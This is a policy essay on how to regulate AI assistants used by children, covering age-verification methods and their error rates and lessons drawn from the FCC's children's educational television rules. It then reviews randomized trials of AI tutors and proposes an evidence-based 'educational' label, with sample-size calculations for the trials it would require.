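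Estimating age from a face has a similar problem near the age limit. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates the method's reliability as low to medium and finds it least accurate for teenagers and young adults. In the worst cases, software may take a 17-year-old for someone over 20 or for a 13-year-old. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports a much better figure in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It credits Yoti with a "positive rate" of 99.3 percent for 13- to 17-year-olds but doesn't give the threshold behind the number. The threshold matters because software that only has to place a 15-year-old below 25 will nearly always succeed, but 22-year-olds will then need another way to prove their age.

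Toys and smart speakers would judge a user's age from voice. Purpose-built software sorts children's voices into age groups fairly well, but general language models are less dependable. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) warns that a model's yes-or-no answer about a speaker's age may contradict its own age estimate, and that users may get a different model from the one evaluators tested. Inspectors should test the finished toy, because the model inside it may not perform as it did in the laboratory.

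These methods affect privacy in different ways. Behavioral estimates of age mostly use data the company already holds, but they give it a reason to profile everyone's conversations. Face estimates require an image that most users have never given the company.

### Signals from parents, and identity documents

ITIF prefers a "child flag" that parents would turn on once, when they set up a phone or tablet. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. Adults without children would not have to do anything, and the chatbot company would learn only that the user is a minor. An app store or a parent's own account with the chatbot company could pass on the same signal.

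Because the flag is optional, children whose parents never set it would get no protection, and they may well be the children with the least supervision. The 2011 survey gives some reason for optimism, because half of the parents insisted on supervising any breach of an age limit, and a flag would give such parents an honest way to stay involved. But it also suggests that some parents would leave the flag off, as they once entered a false birth year. The flag could also miss children who share a family tablet, unless each person has a separate profile.

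An identity document is the most reliable proof of age and the most burdensome. Some adults don't have one, and those who do must give up anonymity to talk to an AI assistant about their health or marriage. Few young children carry official identification, so the method can prove that someone is an adult but rarely that someone is a child. It therefore works only if the service treats everyone without a document as a minor.

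### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It misses 1 million minors and flags 4.5 million adults. A third of the 13.5 million people it flags are adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one and even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

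The company can move the threshold to miss fewer children, but it will then flag more adults. The company decides where to set it, because the child-safety regulations that *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* reviews specify no acceptable error rate, and the FTC asks only for reasonable accuracy. A rule should set a maximum share of missed minors and make the company publish how often it makes each kind of error in each age group, because mistaking a nine-year-old for an adult is a much bigger failure than mistaking a 17-year-old for one.

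The alternative is to give every user the children's version until they prove they are an adult, which California's 2026 law allows. This misses no children at first, but it restricts all 90 million adults. If half of them want the full version, 45 million people must submit a selfie or a document, ten times as many as the classifier inconvenienced. Some children would still get through with an older sibling's face or a parent's license. If 2 percent of children did, the company would miss 200,000 instead of 1 million.

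Which of these is better depends on what the children's version restricts. Most adults would hardly notice if an assistant stopped claiming to be their friend, so a company could apply that rule to everyone and skip the age check. But a two-hour daily limit would be intolerable for someone who uses the assistant at work.

### The dispute over checking everyone

Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation have fought age verification laws for years, mainly because identifying children requires checking the ages of adults as well. The groups argue that adults will avoid lawful but embarrassing subjects if they must identify themselves first, and that stores of identity documents attract thieves. In 2025, for example, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor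 that handled appeals about users' ages.

ITIF agrees about privacy and adds that age checks take the decision away from parents, who know their own child. It also doubts that lawmakers can define which conversations need a check. A law might restrict "sexual" conversations without making clear whether that includes a teenager's questions about sexual orientation. One of the main bills it criticizes is the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would require age verification for companion chatbots and ban minors from them. It approves of the revised CHAT Act, a rival bill that relies on self-reported ages, though the 2011 survey suggests that this approach would miss a great many children.

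New York University researchers note in *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) that after some states required pornography sites to check ages, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. Children blocked from a mainstream chatbot could similarly end up using a worse one.

Supporters of age checks reply that typed birth dates protect almost nobody. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads consumer protection at the FTC, calls the new age-verification tools "some of the most child-protective technologies to emerge in decades," as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Signals Relaxed COPPA Enforcement for Age-Verification Technologies*. OpenAI says in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where they conflict. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* argues that even an imperfect age check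 would stop children who arrive innocently and wouldn't try to get around it.

The objections are strongest against a law that demands documents from everyone, and much weaker against a rule that companies act on what children tell them. Estimating age falls in between. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), which proposes a way to infer from conversation that a user is a minor, warns against taking high-stakes automated action on that inference alone and calls for human review and appeals in uncertain cases. An estimate is reasonable grounds for switching a user to a milder version, but probably not for deleting an account. Adults should also be able to appeal without showing a document.

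A sensible rule would therefore give everyone the protections that are easy to provide, require companies to act on stated ages and parents' signals, and use age estimates to switch on the stricter limits. It would require proof of adulthood only for features that are clearly for adults, such as sexual role play. American law also gives the most support to this last requirement. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Because a chatbot has no fixed library of material to measure, a drafter who wants to rely on the decision should attach the check to the feature itself. A requirement to show identification before asking for help with algebra would be much less likely to survive in court.

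## What happened when television had to be educational

Most rules about children's media forbid things, but the Children's Television Act also required stations to serve children's educational needs. From 1991, the FCC enforced this requirement with a definition so broad that almost any cartoon could meet it. From 1997, it used a detailed test that included a number of hours. The statute and most of the stations stayed the same, so comparing the two periods shows fairly well what a more precise rule can do, although cable channels were competing for the same children throughout.

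### Why commercial stations aired so little

Commercial stations earn their money from advertisers, who pay more to reach large audiences with money to spend. Children are a small audience, and an educational program reaches only some of them, because a lesson that suits a four-year-old bores a ten-year-old, while a cartoon can interest both. *Changes in the Children's Television Marketplace, the Children's Television Act* (Timmer, 2019) describes how slowly the FCC responded. Its own task force concluded in 1979 that the market was failing children, but in 1984 the FCC decided that the market would serve them, and it set no requirements.

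Squire Rushnell, who had run children's television at ABC, later counted how many hours of educational children's programs the three big networks together broadcast each week, and found 11¼ in 1980 and 1¾ in 1990. The FCC's *Policies and Rules Concerning Children's Television Programming* (1995) notes that the broadcasters' trade association disputed the 1980 figure, but a Senate report had described nearly the same decline.

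A station that wanted to do better would also have given up revenue that its rivals kept. This is the best economic argument for imposing a requirement on every station at once.

### The loose rule

The FCC's 1991 rule counted as educational any programming that furthered the "positive development" of children aged 16 and under "in any respect", including their social and emotional needs. Stations had to air some full-length programs designed for children, but the rule did not specify how many hours or what time of day. The FCC set no minimum because a Senate committee had written that it did not intend a numerical standard, and because the FCC thought a number would intrude on the stations' choice of programs.

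The Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, then examined the renewal applications of 58 stations in eight states, the first that had to file under the new law. *TV Stations Faulted for Dearth of Educational Fare* (Walsh, 1992) describes some of the programs that stations claimed as educational. A Detroit station counted *Super Mario Brothers 4* because "Yoshi learns to have more self-confidence", and *Yo Yogi!* because a character learns to catch a bank-robbing cockroach "by using his head, rather than his muscles". A New Orleans station listed an episode of *Leave It to Beaver* for its communication and trust. An Arkansas station listed *Santa Claus Is Coming to Town* because it cleared up some questions about him. FAIR, a media watchdog group, later recalled a Tennessee station's claim that *The Jetsons* "instructs children about the world in the year 2000".

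Few of these claims were plainly false, though people still repeat them because they are funny. The definition covered emotional development in any respect, so a story in which Yoshi gains confidence arguably qualified. To reject it, the FCC would have had to argue about how much confidence a child could pick up from a video game character, and it had set no standard for judging that.

A lawyer for the broadcasters told Walsh that the study covered only the law's first months, when stations unsure what the FCC would accept had put "everything but the kitchen sink" into their applications. That objection was reasonable in 1992 but weaker by 1995, when, according to Education Week, advocates were complaining that stations counted *America's Funniest Home Videos* as educational. The FCC itself had found stations counting game shows and general news.

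The law did produce some real educational programs, including CNN's weekly current-events show for children. But the rule let stations choose the time of day, and some ran such programs at 5:30 or 6 in the morning.

Nobody knew how much educational television there was. *Broadcasters' License Renewal Claims Regarding Children's Educational Programming* (Kunkel and Canepa, 1994) examined 48 stations that sought renewal in 1992. The stations claimed an average of about three and a half hours a week, but many of the programs were of questionable educational value. The broadcasters' association reported a rise from just over 2 hours a week in 1990 to 3.6 in 1993, and independent stations reported 4.6 in early 1994. The FCC decided it couldn't rely on any of these figures, because the stations themselves had judged which programs were educational. Four years after adopting the rule, it couldn't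 tell whether the rule had increased educational programming. A drafter should probably worry about this as much as about the silly claims, because a regulator that can't measure compliance also can't show that a stricter rule is necessary.

### What the 1996 rule required

The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996) created a category called core programming. A program belonged to it only if it met six conditions:

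- educating and informing children aged 16 and under was "a significant purpose" of the program
- the station stated the educational objective and the target age group in writing
- it aired between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m.
- it ran on a regular schedule, at least once a week
- it lasted at least 30 minutes
- the station identified it as educational at the start of the broadcast and gave the same information to program guides.

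A station that averaged three hours of core programming a week over six months could check a box on its renewal application, and FCC staff could approve that part of the application without further review. Staff could also approve a station that averaged somewhat less than three hours if it showed an equal commitment through specials, short segments and other educational programs. Any other station had to make its case to the full Commission. The penalties for falling short ranged from a letter of admonition to fines and, in extreme cases, a hearing on whether the station should keep its license.

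Airing three hours was therefore a way to make license renewal easy, not strictly a requirement. This made the rule easier to defend under the First Amendment. That mattered because President Reagan had vetoed an earlier version of the Act as unconstitutional, and President George H. W. Bush had doubts about the 1990 Act but let it become law. Timmer concludes that the three-hour guideline would probably survive a challenge because courts allow more regulation of broadcasters than of other media.

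Some of the six conditions targeted specific ways stations had evaded the requirement. The 7 a.m. start time addressed the roughly one-fifth of educational programs that had been airing earlier, when few children were watching. On weekdays, 1.3 million children were watching at 6 a.m. and 5.1 million at 7. The 30-minute minimum excluded the short segments that stations had been placing between cartoons. Stations also had to write down each program's educational objective, which made them decide in advance what it was supposed to teach.

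Anyone with a clock, a program guide and a copy of the station's report can check most of these conditions, but not the significant-purpose condition. The FCC said that a message tacked on to the beginning or end of an entertainment program would not satisfy it. Otherwise the agency would ordinarily rely on the "good faith judgment of broadcasters", and it declined to require stations to consult independent educational experts. Stations had to file public reports explaining how each program qualified and name an employee to take comments. The FCC expected parents and teachers to read the reports and object to bad claims, and it meant to review programs itself only as a last resort.

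### The stations met the number

The FCC's *Three-Year Review of Broadcaster Implementation of the Children's Television Rules* (2001) examined reports from 130 commercial stations for 1997 to 1999. The stations averaged about four hours of core programming a week, and more than half aired either three or three and a half. These were the stations' own reports, but researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found much the same when they compiled schedules for Philadelphia. *Is the Three-Hour Rule Living Up to Its Potential?* (Jordan, 2000) puts the average for the city's ten commercial stations at 3.4 hours a week. One independent station fell half an hour short of three hours because its program for preschoolers aired at 6 a.m., too early to count, and it later moved the program to an eligible time.

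The average of 3.4 hours is almost exactly what stations had claimed in 1992, so the rule did not raise the reported figure. It changed which programs stations could count and when they aired them. Schmitt (1999), in *The Three-Hour Rule*, found that the amount of educational programming in Philadelphia had stayed fairly stable since January 1997, before the rule took effect, but that stations were airing less of it before dawn.

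The clearest increase came from the networks. Rushnell's figure for 1990 was 1¾ hours a week, while Jordan's schedule for 1999–2000 lists 9½ hours a week of core programs supplied by ABC, CBS and NBC. The comparison is rough because the later total relies on the networks' own labels. Rushnell had projected 5¾ hours for 1994–95, so part of the recovery came before the rule, possibly because the FCC was already threatening to adopt one.

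Stations also tended to treat the minimum as a target. In 2008 the advocacy group Children Now found that 59 percent of broadcasters aired no more than the required three hours. The networks had begun supplying their affiliates with ready-made blocks of about three hours, and local productions declined. Schmitt found that 27 percent of the locally made programs listed in stations' reports for December 1997 or 1998 were no longer airing as core programming. None of Philadelphia's ten stations had a locally produced core program.

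It was harder to hold stations to the weekly schedule because live sports aired during the same Saturday hours. The FCC found that stations overall moved or dropped 5.4 percent of core programs, while affiliates of the three big networks moved or dropped 9.8 percent. The rate was 16 percent in the West and 6 percent in the East, presumably because an early afternoon game in New York begins on Saturday morning in Los Angeles. In Philadelphia, the CBS station displaced two cartoons 16 times each in 26 weeks. It gave one of them, *Mythic Warriors*, a substitute slot at 5 a.m., which was too early to count as core programming.

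### The quality varied

To judge whether the programs taught anything, the Annenberg researchers watched three episodes of each one, covering 41 titles in the 1999–2000 season. Coders gave each episode up to four points for having a clear lesson, building the lesson into the story, involving the target age group, and applying to children's own lives, and up to four more for their overall judgment of its educational quality. Episodes with more than about 6.7 points out of 8 counted as highly educational, and those with 3.3 or less as minimally educational.

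By this measure, 20 percent of the episodes were highly educational, 57 percent moderately and 23 percent minimally. The year before, the figures were 33, 46 and 21 percent. Schmitt also rated 273 episodes from outside Philadelphia and found about a quarter of them minimally educational, so Philadelphia was not unusual. In each of the rule's first three seasons, between a fifth and a quarter of the programming stations called educational had little educational value.

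The 23 percent estimate may be too low because producers or networks supplied most of the episodes themselves, and Schmitt noticed that syndicated programs recorded off the air scored lower than those that companies had sent in. But it overstates how often a child who turned on a labeled program at random would find one without educational content, because the better programs often aired every weekday and the weaker ones once a week. When Jordan counted each program as often as it aired, only 11 percent of a typical week's educational broadcasts were likely to lack educational content.

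The weak programs were mostly for teenagers, and more than half of the lowest-rated titles were about sports. NBC counted *NBA Inside Stuff* as educational, and Fox counted *NFL Under the Helmet*, whose three episodes all scored in the bottom group. A syndicated game show asked teenage contestants to spell "commitment". The adult coders had trouble working out how the clues fit together in Fox's *Sherlock Holmes in the 22nd Century*.

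The definition of educational programming covered anyone up to 16 and counted social and emotional lessons equally with academic ones, so a sitcom about high school friends could qualify if it dealt with honesty. Of the big networks' episodes, 58 percent had mainly social or emotional lessons. Many of these were good, and Jordan's best-rated programs include *Doug*, a cartoon about a boy's worries, but it is easy to claim a social or emotional lesson for almost any story.

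The FCC had also declined to require stations to serve particular age groups. Of the 34 hours of programming a week in Philadelphia, four were for preschoolers and 21 for elementary-age children.

Children Now's study gave the programs lower ratings. According to Next TV's *1 in 8 Kids Shows Meet Educational Bar*, the researchers, including Dale Kunkel, who had also studied the 1992 renewals, rated 120 episodes from 24 markets and found one in eight highly educational. The drop from one in five to one in eight is not good evidence that programs got worse, because Children Now used six criteria where Annenberg had used four plus an overall judgment, and its sample included public television. In both studies the best programs were a small minority, and after a decade of reports, labels and written objectives, stations were still meeting their required hours with programs that taught very little.

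### Univision and the telenovelas

The FCC's most expensive action under the rule concerned the requirement that a program have education as a significant purpose, which the agency had left to broadcasters' good faith. Stations owned by Univision, the largest Spanish-language network, had met their obligation to children by reporting *Cómplices al Rescate* ("Friends to the Rescue") as their core program. It was a telenovela, or soap opera, starring 11-year-old twin girls. In 2005 the communications office of the United Church of Christ asked the FCC not to renew the license of Univision's Cleveland station. The church argued that the program was for a general audience and did not have a significant educational purpose. Its hired expert called any educational content "incidental" at best, according to Education Week's *Federal File* (2007). The National Hispanic Media Coalition then filed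 a similar petition against the San Francisco station over two other telenovelas.

Univision's shareholders had agreed to sell the company for about $13.7 billion, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2007). The sale needed the FCC's consent, and the buyers could not take over the licenses while the complaints were pending. Next TV's *Univision Agrees To Pay $24M To Settle Kids TV Complaint* reports that Univision paid $24 million and accepted two years of conditions to settle complaints covering 24 stations over 116 weeks.

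The payment comes to roughly $8,600 per station per week if every station relied on the telenovelas for the whole period, and it was less than 0.2 percent of the sale price. How the case arose matters more than the amount. Univision had told the FCC in its own filings which program it was counting, but the challenge came from a church and an advocacy group, as the FCC had planned. They got results because they filed when Univision needed something from the FCC. Because Univision settled, the FCC did not have to rule on how much teaching makes education a significant purpose.

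### Few children watched

The FCC's plan depended on parents using the labels to find educational programs, which would raise the ratings, and complaining about the bad ones. But a national survey of 1,235 parents in 2000, cited by Jordan, found that only 45 percent knew that any on-screen label for educational programs existed. Given the names of educational programs their children regularly watched, parents recognized only a third as carrying the label. More than half of those whose children regularly watched *Oprah* believed it was labeled educational for children.

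The labels were partly to blame. The FCC had let each station design its own, so ABC used a lightbulb, NBC a bald head with glasses, and CBS the letters E/I in circles. The label had to appear only at the beginning of a program and was often on screen for just a few seconds. *TV Guide* printed an icon for several months, then dropped it because it cluttered the page. The FCC's three-year review still counted stations as compliant for sending the information to the guides. By 2019 the rules required every core program to show the same E/I label throughout.

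By then far fewer children were watching broadcast television. The FCC cited Nielsen figures in the Federal Register (2019) when it explained why it was loosening the rules. Between 2000 and 2017, daily viewing of broadcast television among children aged 2 to 16 fell from 115 minutes to 37, while their viewing of internet video rose from 2 minutes to 123. NBC and CBS reported that 95 percent of the audience for their stations' educational children's programs was over 18, and around two-thirds was over 55. On average, fewer than 90 children per station watched any given core program through an antenna. The broadcasters' association submitted these figures while asking for looser rules, and the last one excludes children who watched the same program by cable.

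The FCC kept the total at 156 hours a year, or three hours a week, but made it easier to reach. Programs may now air as early as 6 a.m. Stations must still air at least 26 hours each quarter on a regular weekly schedule, about two hours a week. The remaining 52 hours a year can be specials or other programs without a weekly slot, and stations that choose the second of two compliance options can include short segments. The FCC had proposed dropping the weekly requirement but kept it after Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, pointed to research showing that children learn more from repeated episodes with familiar characters than from one-off programs.

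The evidence for the 6 a.m. start was weaker than it looked. In 1996 the FCC found that fewer than 5 percent of children were watching at a given moment at 6 a.m. on weekdays. The 20.7 percent it relied on in 2019 was the share who had used a television at some point between 6 and 7 a.m. during an average week, so a child who turned the set on once counted the same as one who watched daily. Comparing the two figures can't show that early viewing had quadrupled.

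The main objection to loosening the rules was that cable and online services mostly offered entertainment and that poorer families were less likely to have them. The FCC accepted part of this. About 16 million households relied on an antenna, and 74 percent of lower-income families with young children had high-speed internet, compared with 96 percent of higher-income ones. The FCC kept the guideline largely for the sake of antenna-reliant and lower-income households, though the audience figures cast doubt on whether their children were watching.

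### Paying for programs instead

Public television's experience suggests that broadcasting could still reach children, despite the small audiences. PBS, the public broadcasting network, launched a free channel that shows children's programs around the clock, on the air and online. Since then, according to the public stations' filing with the FCC, the time children spend with PBS has risen 47 percent in low-income families and 32 percent in homes that rely on broadcast television. These are the stations' own numbers, but they cover the kind of households the FCC was worried about, and children's viewing of broadcast television was falling over the same period.

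There is also better evidence that public programs teach. The FCC's 1995 proposal cites studies in which children who watched *Sesame Street* and *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood* learned the concepts and skills they taught. The stations' 2019 filing describes a study in which young children who used PBS KIDS material gained a month and a half of literacy development beyond typical growth. Studies of the commercial programs mostly rated episodes, which shows whether they contained a lesson but not whether children learned it. There seems to be no comparable evidence of learning for the three-hour rule as a whole. In Children Now's ratings, four of the eight programs with the highest educational content were on PBS, including *Sesame Street*.

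Some commercial programs did as well as these, so public money isn't the only way to get a good program. But commercial stations, unlike public ones, lose advertising revenue when they make a program for four-year-olds that no ten-year-old will watch. Under the three-hour rule, they could reduce that loss by choosing cheap programs, weak lessons and unpopular hours.

The 1990 Act also created an endowment to support children's educational programs, and its advisers had $2 million to spend when they first met in 1992. Univision later paid the government $24 million, twelve times that amount, for counting telenovelas as educational programs.

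## Deciding whether to require AI assistants to be educational

The three-hour guideline got stations to air the required hours, but many of the programs taught little. Someone drafting a rule for AI assistants can choose among four approaches, each with a counterpart in television:

- a duty to teach, under which any company that serves children must offer them something educational, like the three-hour guideline
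- a label with a standard behind it, under which a company may call an assistant educational only after showing that children learn from it (stations put the E/I label on programs that they had judged themselves)
- public money for good products, like the funding behind PBS
- no requirement, which was roughly the FCC's policy from 1984 until the 1990 Act.

AI assistants are easier to test for educational value than television programs were. Researchers measured what children learned from *Sesame Street*, but nobody could have done that for every program that stations counted as educational. One trial can test an assistant that millions of children use, or compare several assistants. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people studying for the GRE, an American graduate school admission exam, to a human tutor, no tutor or one of several AI tutors, without telling them which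 AI model they had. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

Classifying an assistant is harder, though. Everyone who watches a cartoon sees the same content, but the same assistant can explain fractions to one pupil and do the next pupil's homework. A regulator therefore can't call an assistant educational without specifying how it is set up and who is using it.

### What happened when students lost the assistant

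In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues divided nearly 1,000 high school math students in Turkey into three groups. One group practiced with an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a version that was given teachers' solutions to the problems and told to offer hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes. Both assistants ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

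During practice, the unrestricted group scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and the hint group scored 127 percent higher. On an exam taken afterward without AI, the unrestricted group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, and the hint group scored about the same.

Researchers usually report such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, so that they can compare trials that used different tests. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a loss of 0.19 standard deviations for the unrestricted group and 0.01 for the hint group.

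The most likely cause of the loss is copying. Hallitschke and colleagues note that students simply asked for the answer in 56 percent of first interactions. The unrestricted version was right only 51 percent of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, which means many students copied mistakes. Current models rarely get high school math wrong, so students would copy fewer mistakes but have more reason to copy. The harm could therefore be smaller or larger today.

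Hallitschke and colleagues also cite a study that followed 26,811 Chinese pupils over 30 months. Pupils who used general-audience AI scored 18 percent higher on homework and cut their average time per assignment from 64 minutes to 45, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months. The study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial, but it found the same pattern.

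A regulator therefore can't rely on scores that children earn with the assistant's help. Students scored much higher with the hint version, yet learned no more than those with a textbook. Children's own opinions are not much better evidence. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* reports that students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

### Newer trials in classrooms

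Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from Sierra Leone. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade math classes at 12 schools. Google DeepMind and its partner Fab AI randomly chose half of the classes in each school to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini assistant that mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. Those classes used it in two of their four weekly periods for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs.

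The Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on a test written by an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. Students who were already strong in math gained the most. The trial took place in a country short of qualified teachers and tested a package that included trained teachers and a monitor stationed at each school. A child using the same mode alone at home in the United States might gain much less.

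*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a longer trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who had fallen behind in math used Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial sessions. Khanmigo gives hints rather than answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included practice software without a chatbot.

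Over two school years, the program raised math scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Oreopoulos and Low note that students gain about as much from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all the students whose messages they examined tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of the messages contained a math question or a step of reasoning. At roughly $15 per student per year, the program may still be good value, but the trial provides little evidence that the chatbot caused the gains.

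The third trial was of adult students at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, to teach with or without an assistant built on GPT-4o, another older OpenAI model. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

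This result is hard to take at face value. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of students with access ever used the assistant, and only two instructors ended the term with its tutoring mode switched on. If the harm fell only on users, each of them would have lost roughly 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), which is implausibly large. Chance differences between a small number of instructors seem a more likely explanation, or perhaps instructors taught differently once their students had the tool.

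*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a larger trial, in which instructors designed their own AI tools for 55 science and math classes with 7,200 students. The students did better on exams taken without AI. The Maryland instructors could also adjust their assistant, but few did.

### An example standard

These results are a reason not to require AI assistants to teach. A company could meet such a requirement by adding a study mode that few children open, much as stations once aired educational programs before dawn. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) found that even during supervised class time, nearly half of the elementary pupils assigned to use an AI reading platform on their own never did. The requirement would also be harder to defend in court than the one on broadcasters. But with no requirement at all, parents and schools would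 have to choose AI assistants based on claims they can't check.

A label with a standard behind it looks like the best of the four. It would leave companies free to sell assistants that make no educational claims, and it could read like this:

A company may market an AI assistant as educational for children only if:

1. The company names the age group and the skill, for example "comparing fractions, ages 9 to 11".
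2. Independent researchers have randomly assigned children of that age either to use the assistant, in the form in which the company sells it, or to carry on as usual.
3. All the children have then taken a test of that skill without the assistant. An outside examiner wrote the test, and the children assigned to the assistant scored higher on average, by more than chance would readily explain.
4. The company registered the trial in advance and has published the result, along with the model it used, the hours of use and the number of children who dropped out.

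Naming the age and skill matters because the FCC defined educational programming so broadly that nearly any story could qualify. It also keeps a company from claiming more than its trial showed. Google limited its trial to students aged 13 and over, so the trial provides no evidence about nine-year-olds. Testing the assistant as sold prevents a similar problem. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 British pupils, an AI tutor did at least as well as human tutors, but a person reviewed every message it drafted. That result couldn't support a label for the same tutor working unsupervised.

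The average has to include children who were assigned the assistant and ignored it. Otherwise a company will report results for its most active users. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded Khan Academy, "anchor[s] on" a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from the Tennessee trial. That figure does come from the paper, but it is the implied effect for students who took part for a full year, about twice the average for everyone assigned. A parent choosing a tutor needs to know what it does for the typical child who gets it. Comparing heavy users with light users is even worse. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona study of Goblins, a math practice tool with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, but they may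 have been more motivated.

Companies must register their trials and publish the failures because a worthless product will occasionally pass one by luck. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a company that ran 40 trials of such a product could expect about one to show a significant gain.

Under this standard, the Turkish hint version would not earn the label because, although it did no harm, students learned no more with it than with the textbook. Gemini's Guided Learning would earn it for math in teacher-led classes of students 13 and over, if the regulator accepted Google's partners as independent enough. Khan Academy with Khanmigo would be a borderline case because its gain per term is statistically significant, but its yearly gain, averaged over both years, narrowly misses the threshold.

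Software updates can make the results of any such test outdated. Google replaced the model in Gemini during the Sierra Leone trial, and running a trial of every new version would cost too much. A drafter could let the label last two years and require companies to report in the meantime how the tutor behaves. In Sierra Leone, for example, Google found that 2.1 percent of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. If that figure rose to 30 percent after an update, the trial's results would no longer apply to the product.

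### How many children a trial needs

The trial has to be large enough to tell a real gain from luck. For two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of children in each is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², where d is the gain in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting a real gain of size d. For a gain of 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392, or about 400 children per group.

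Researchers can test a homework app that way, assigning children individually. For a product that teachers use in lessons, they usually have to assign whole classes. Children in the same class tend to have similar scores, so each extra child adds less information. The number of children needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the class size and r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 children in a class and r at 0.15, the factor is 4.6.

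| Gain to detect (standard deviations) | Children per group, assigned one by one | Children per group, assigned by class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 175 | about 800 (32 classes) |
| 0.2 | about 400 | about 1,800 (72 classes) |
| 0.1 | about 1,600 | about 7,200 (288 classes) |

The Sierra Leone trial lost precision this way. Although 1,423 students took both the opening and final tests, its confidence interval is about as wide as that of a trial that assigned 290 students individually. If opening and final scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the opening scores cuts the number of students needed from 400 to about 200.

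Choosing 0.2 as the target is partly a policy decision, because smaller gains can still be worthwhile. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a gain of 0.15 on a certification exam from letting software choose each student's next practice problem, and detecting a gain of that size reliably takes about 700 students per group. A trial with 400 per group would detect a gain the size of Tennessee's only about one time in six. The standard would therefore favor products with large effects and companies that can afford trials big enough to detect small ones.

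### Who pays for the trials

Cost is the most serious objection. K-12 Dive reported that Khan Academy, one of the best-known online education providers, had not run a randomized trial of Khanmigo because of the expense and other challenges. Outside researchers eventually ran one with grants, but a start-up with six employees is unlikely to get that kind of help.

Rapid trials and shared control groups can make testing cheaper. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), practitioners ran rapid randomized trials of Medly, an AI tutoring platform, in which students preparing for British science exams either used it or revised on their own as usual. Quick trials suit a product that changes every few months, but they can't show whether a gain lasts. Small developers could also share a control group. Five separate trials with 400 children per group need 4,000 children, while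 one trial that compares five products with a single control group needs 2,400.

Governments could pay for shared trials of this kind, which would probably do more good per dollar than subsidizing any one company's tutor. They could also pay for an assistant, as in Germany, where schools have a publicly provided chatbot and teachers control pupils' access. The case for doing so is strongest where the market is weakest, which may be for young children. Commercial television neglected preschoolers, and most of the trials described here involved students of 11 or older.

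Public purchasing would give the label force that the law alone might not. A government can't threaten a chatbot company with the loss of a license, but a state or school district can refuse to buy AI tutors that haven't earned the label.

### Whether the government would be judging lessons

The FCC avoided deciding whether a program was educational because that meant judging its content. The standard requires only that a company be able to prove its own claim, which regulators already require of advertisers. In 2016 the maker of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle FTC charges that it lacked adequate evidence for its claims that the games improved performance at school and work.

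The objection still applies, because someone has to approve the tests. Approving a test of fractions or spelling is fairly uncontroversial, but an official test of what a child should know about the Civil War would start a fight that the regulator would probably lose. The standard should begin with math, reading and foreign languages, where good tests exist. It wouldn't help a parent who wants an assistant that makes a child more curious, and some companies would neglect such goals in favor of what the tests measure.

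### Children who want the answer

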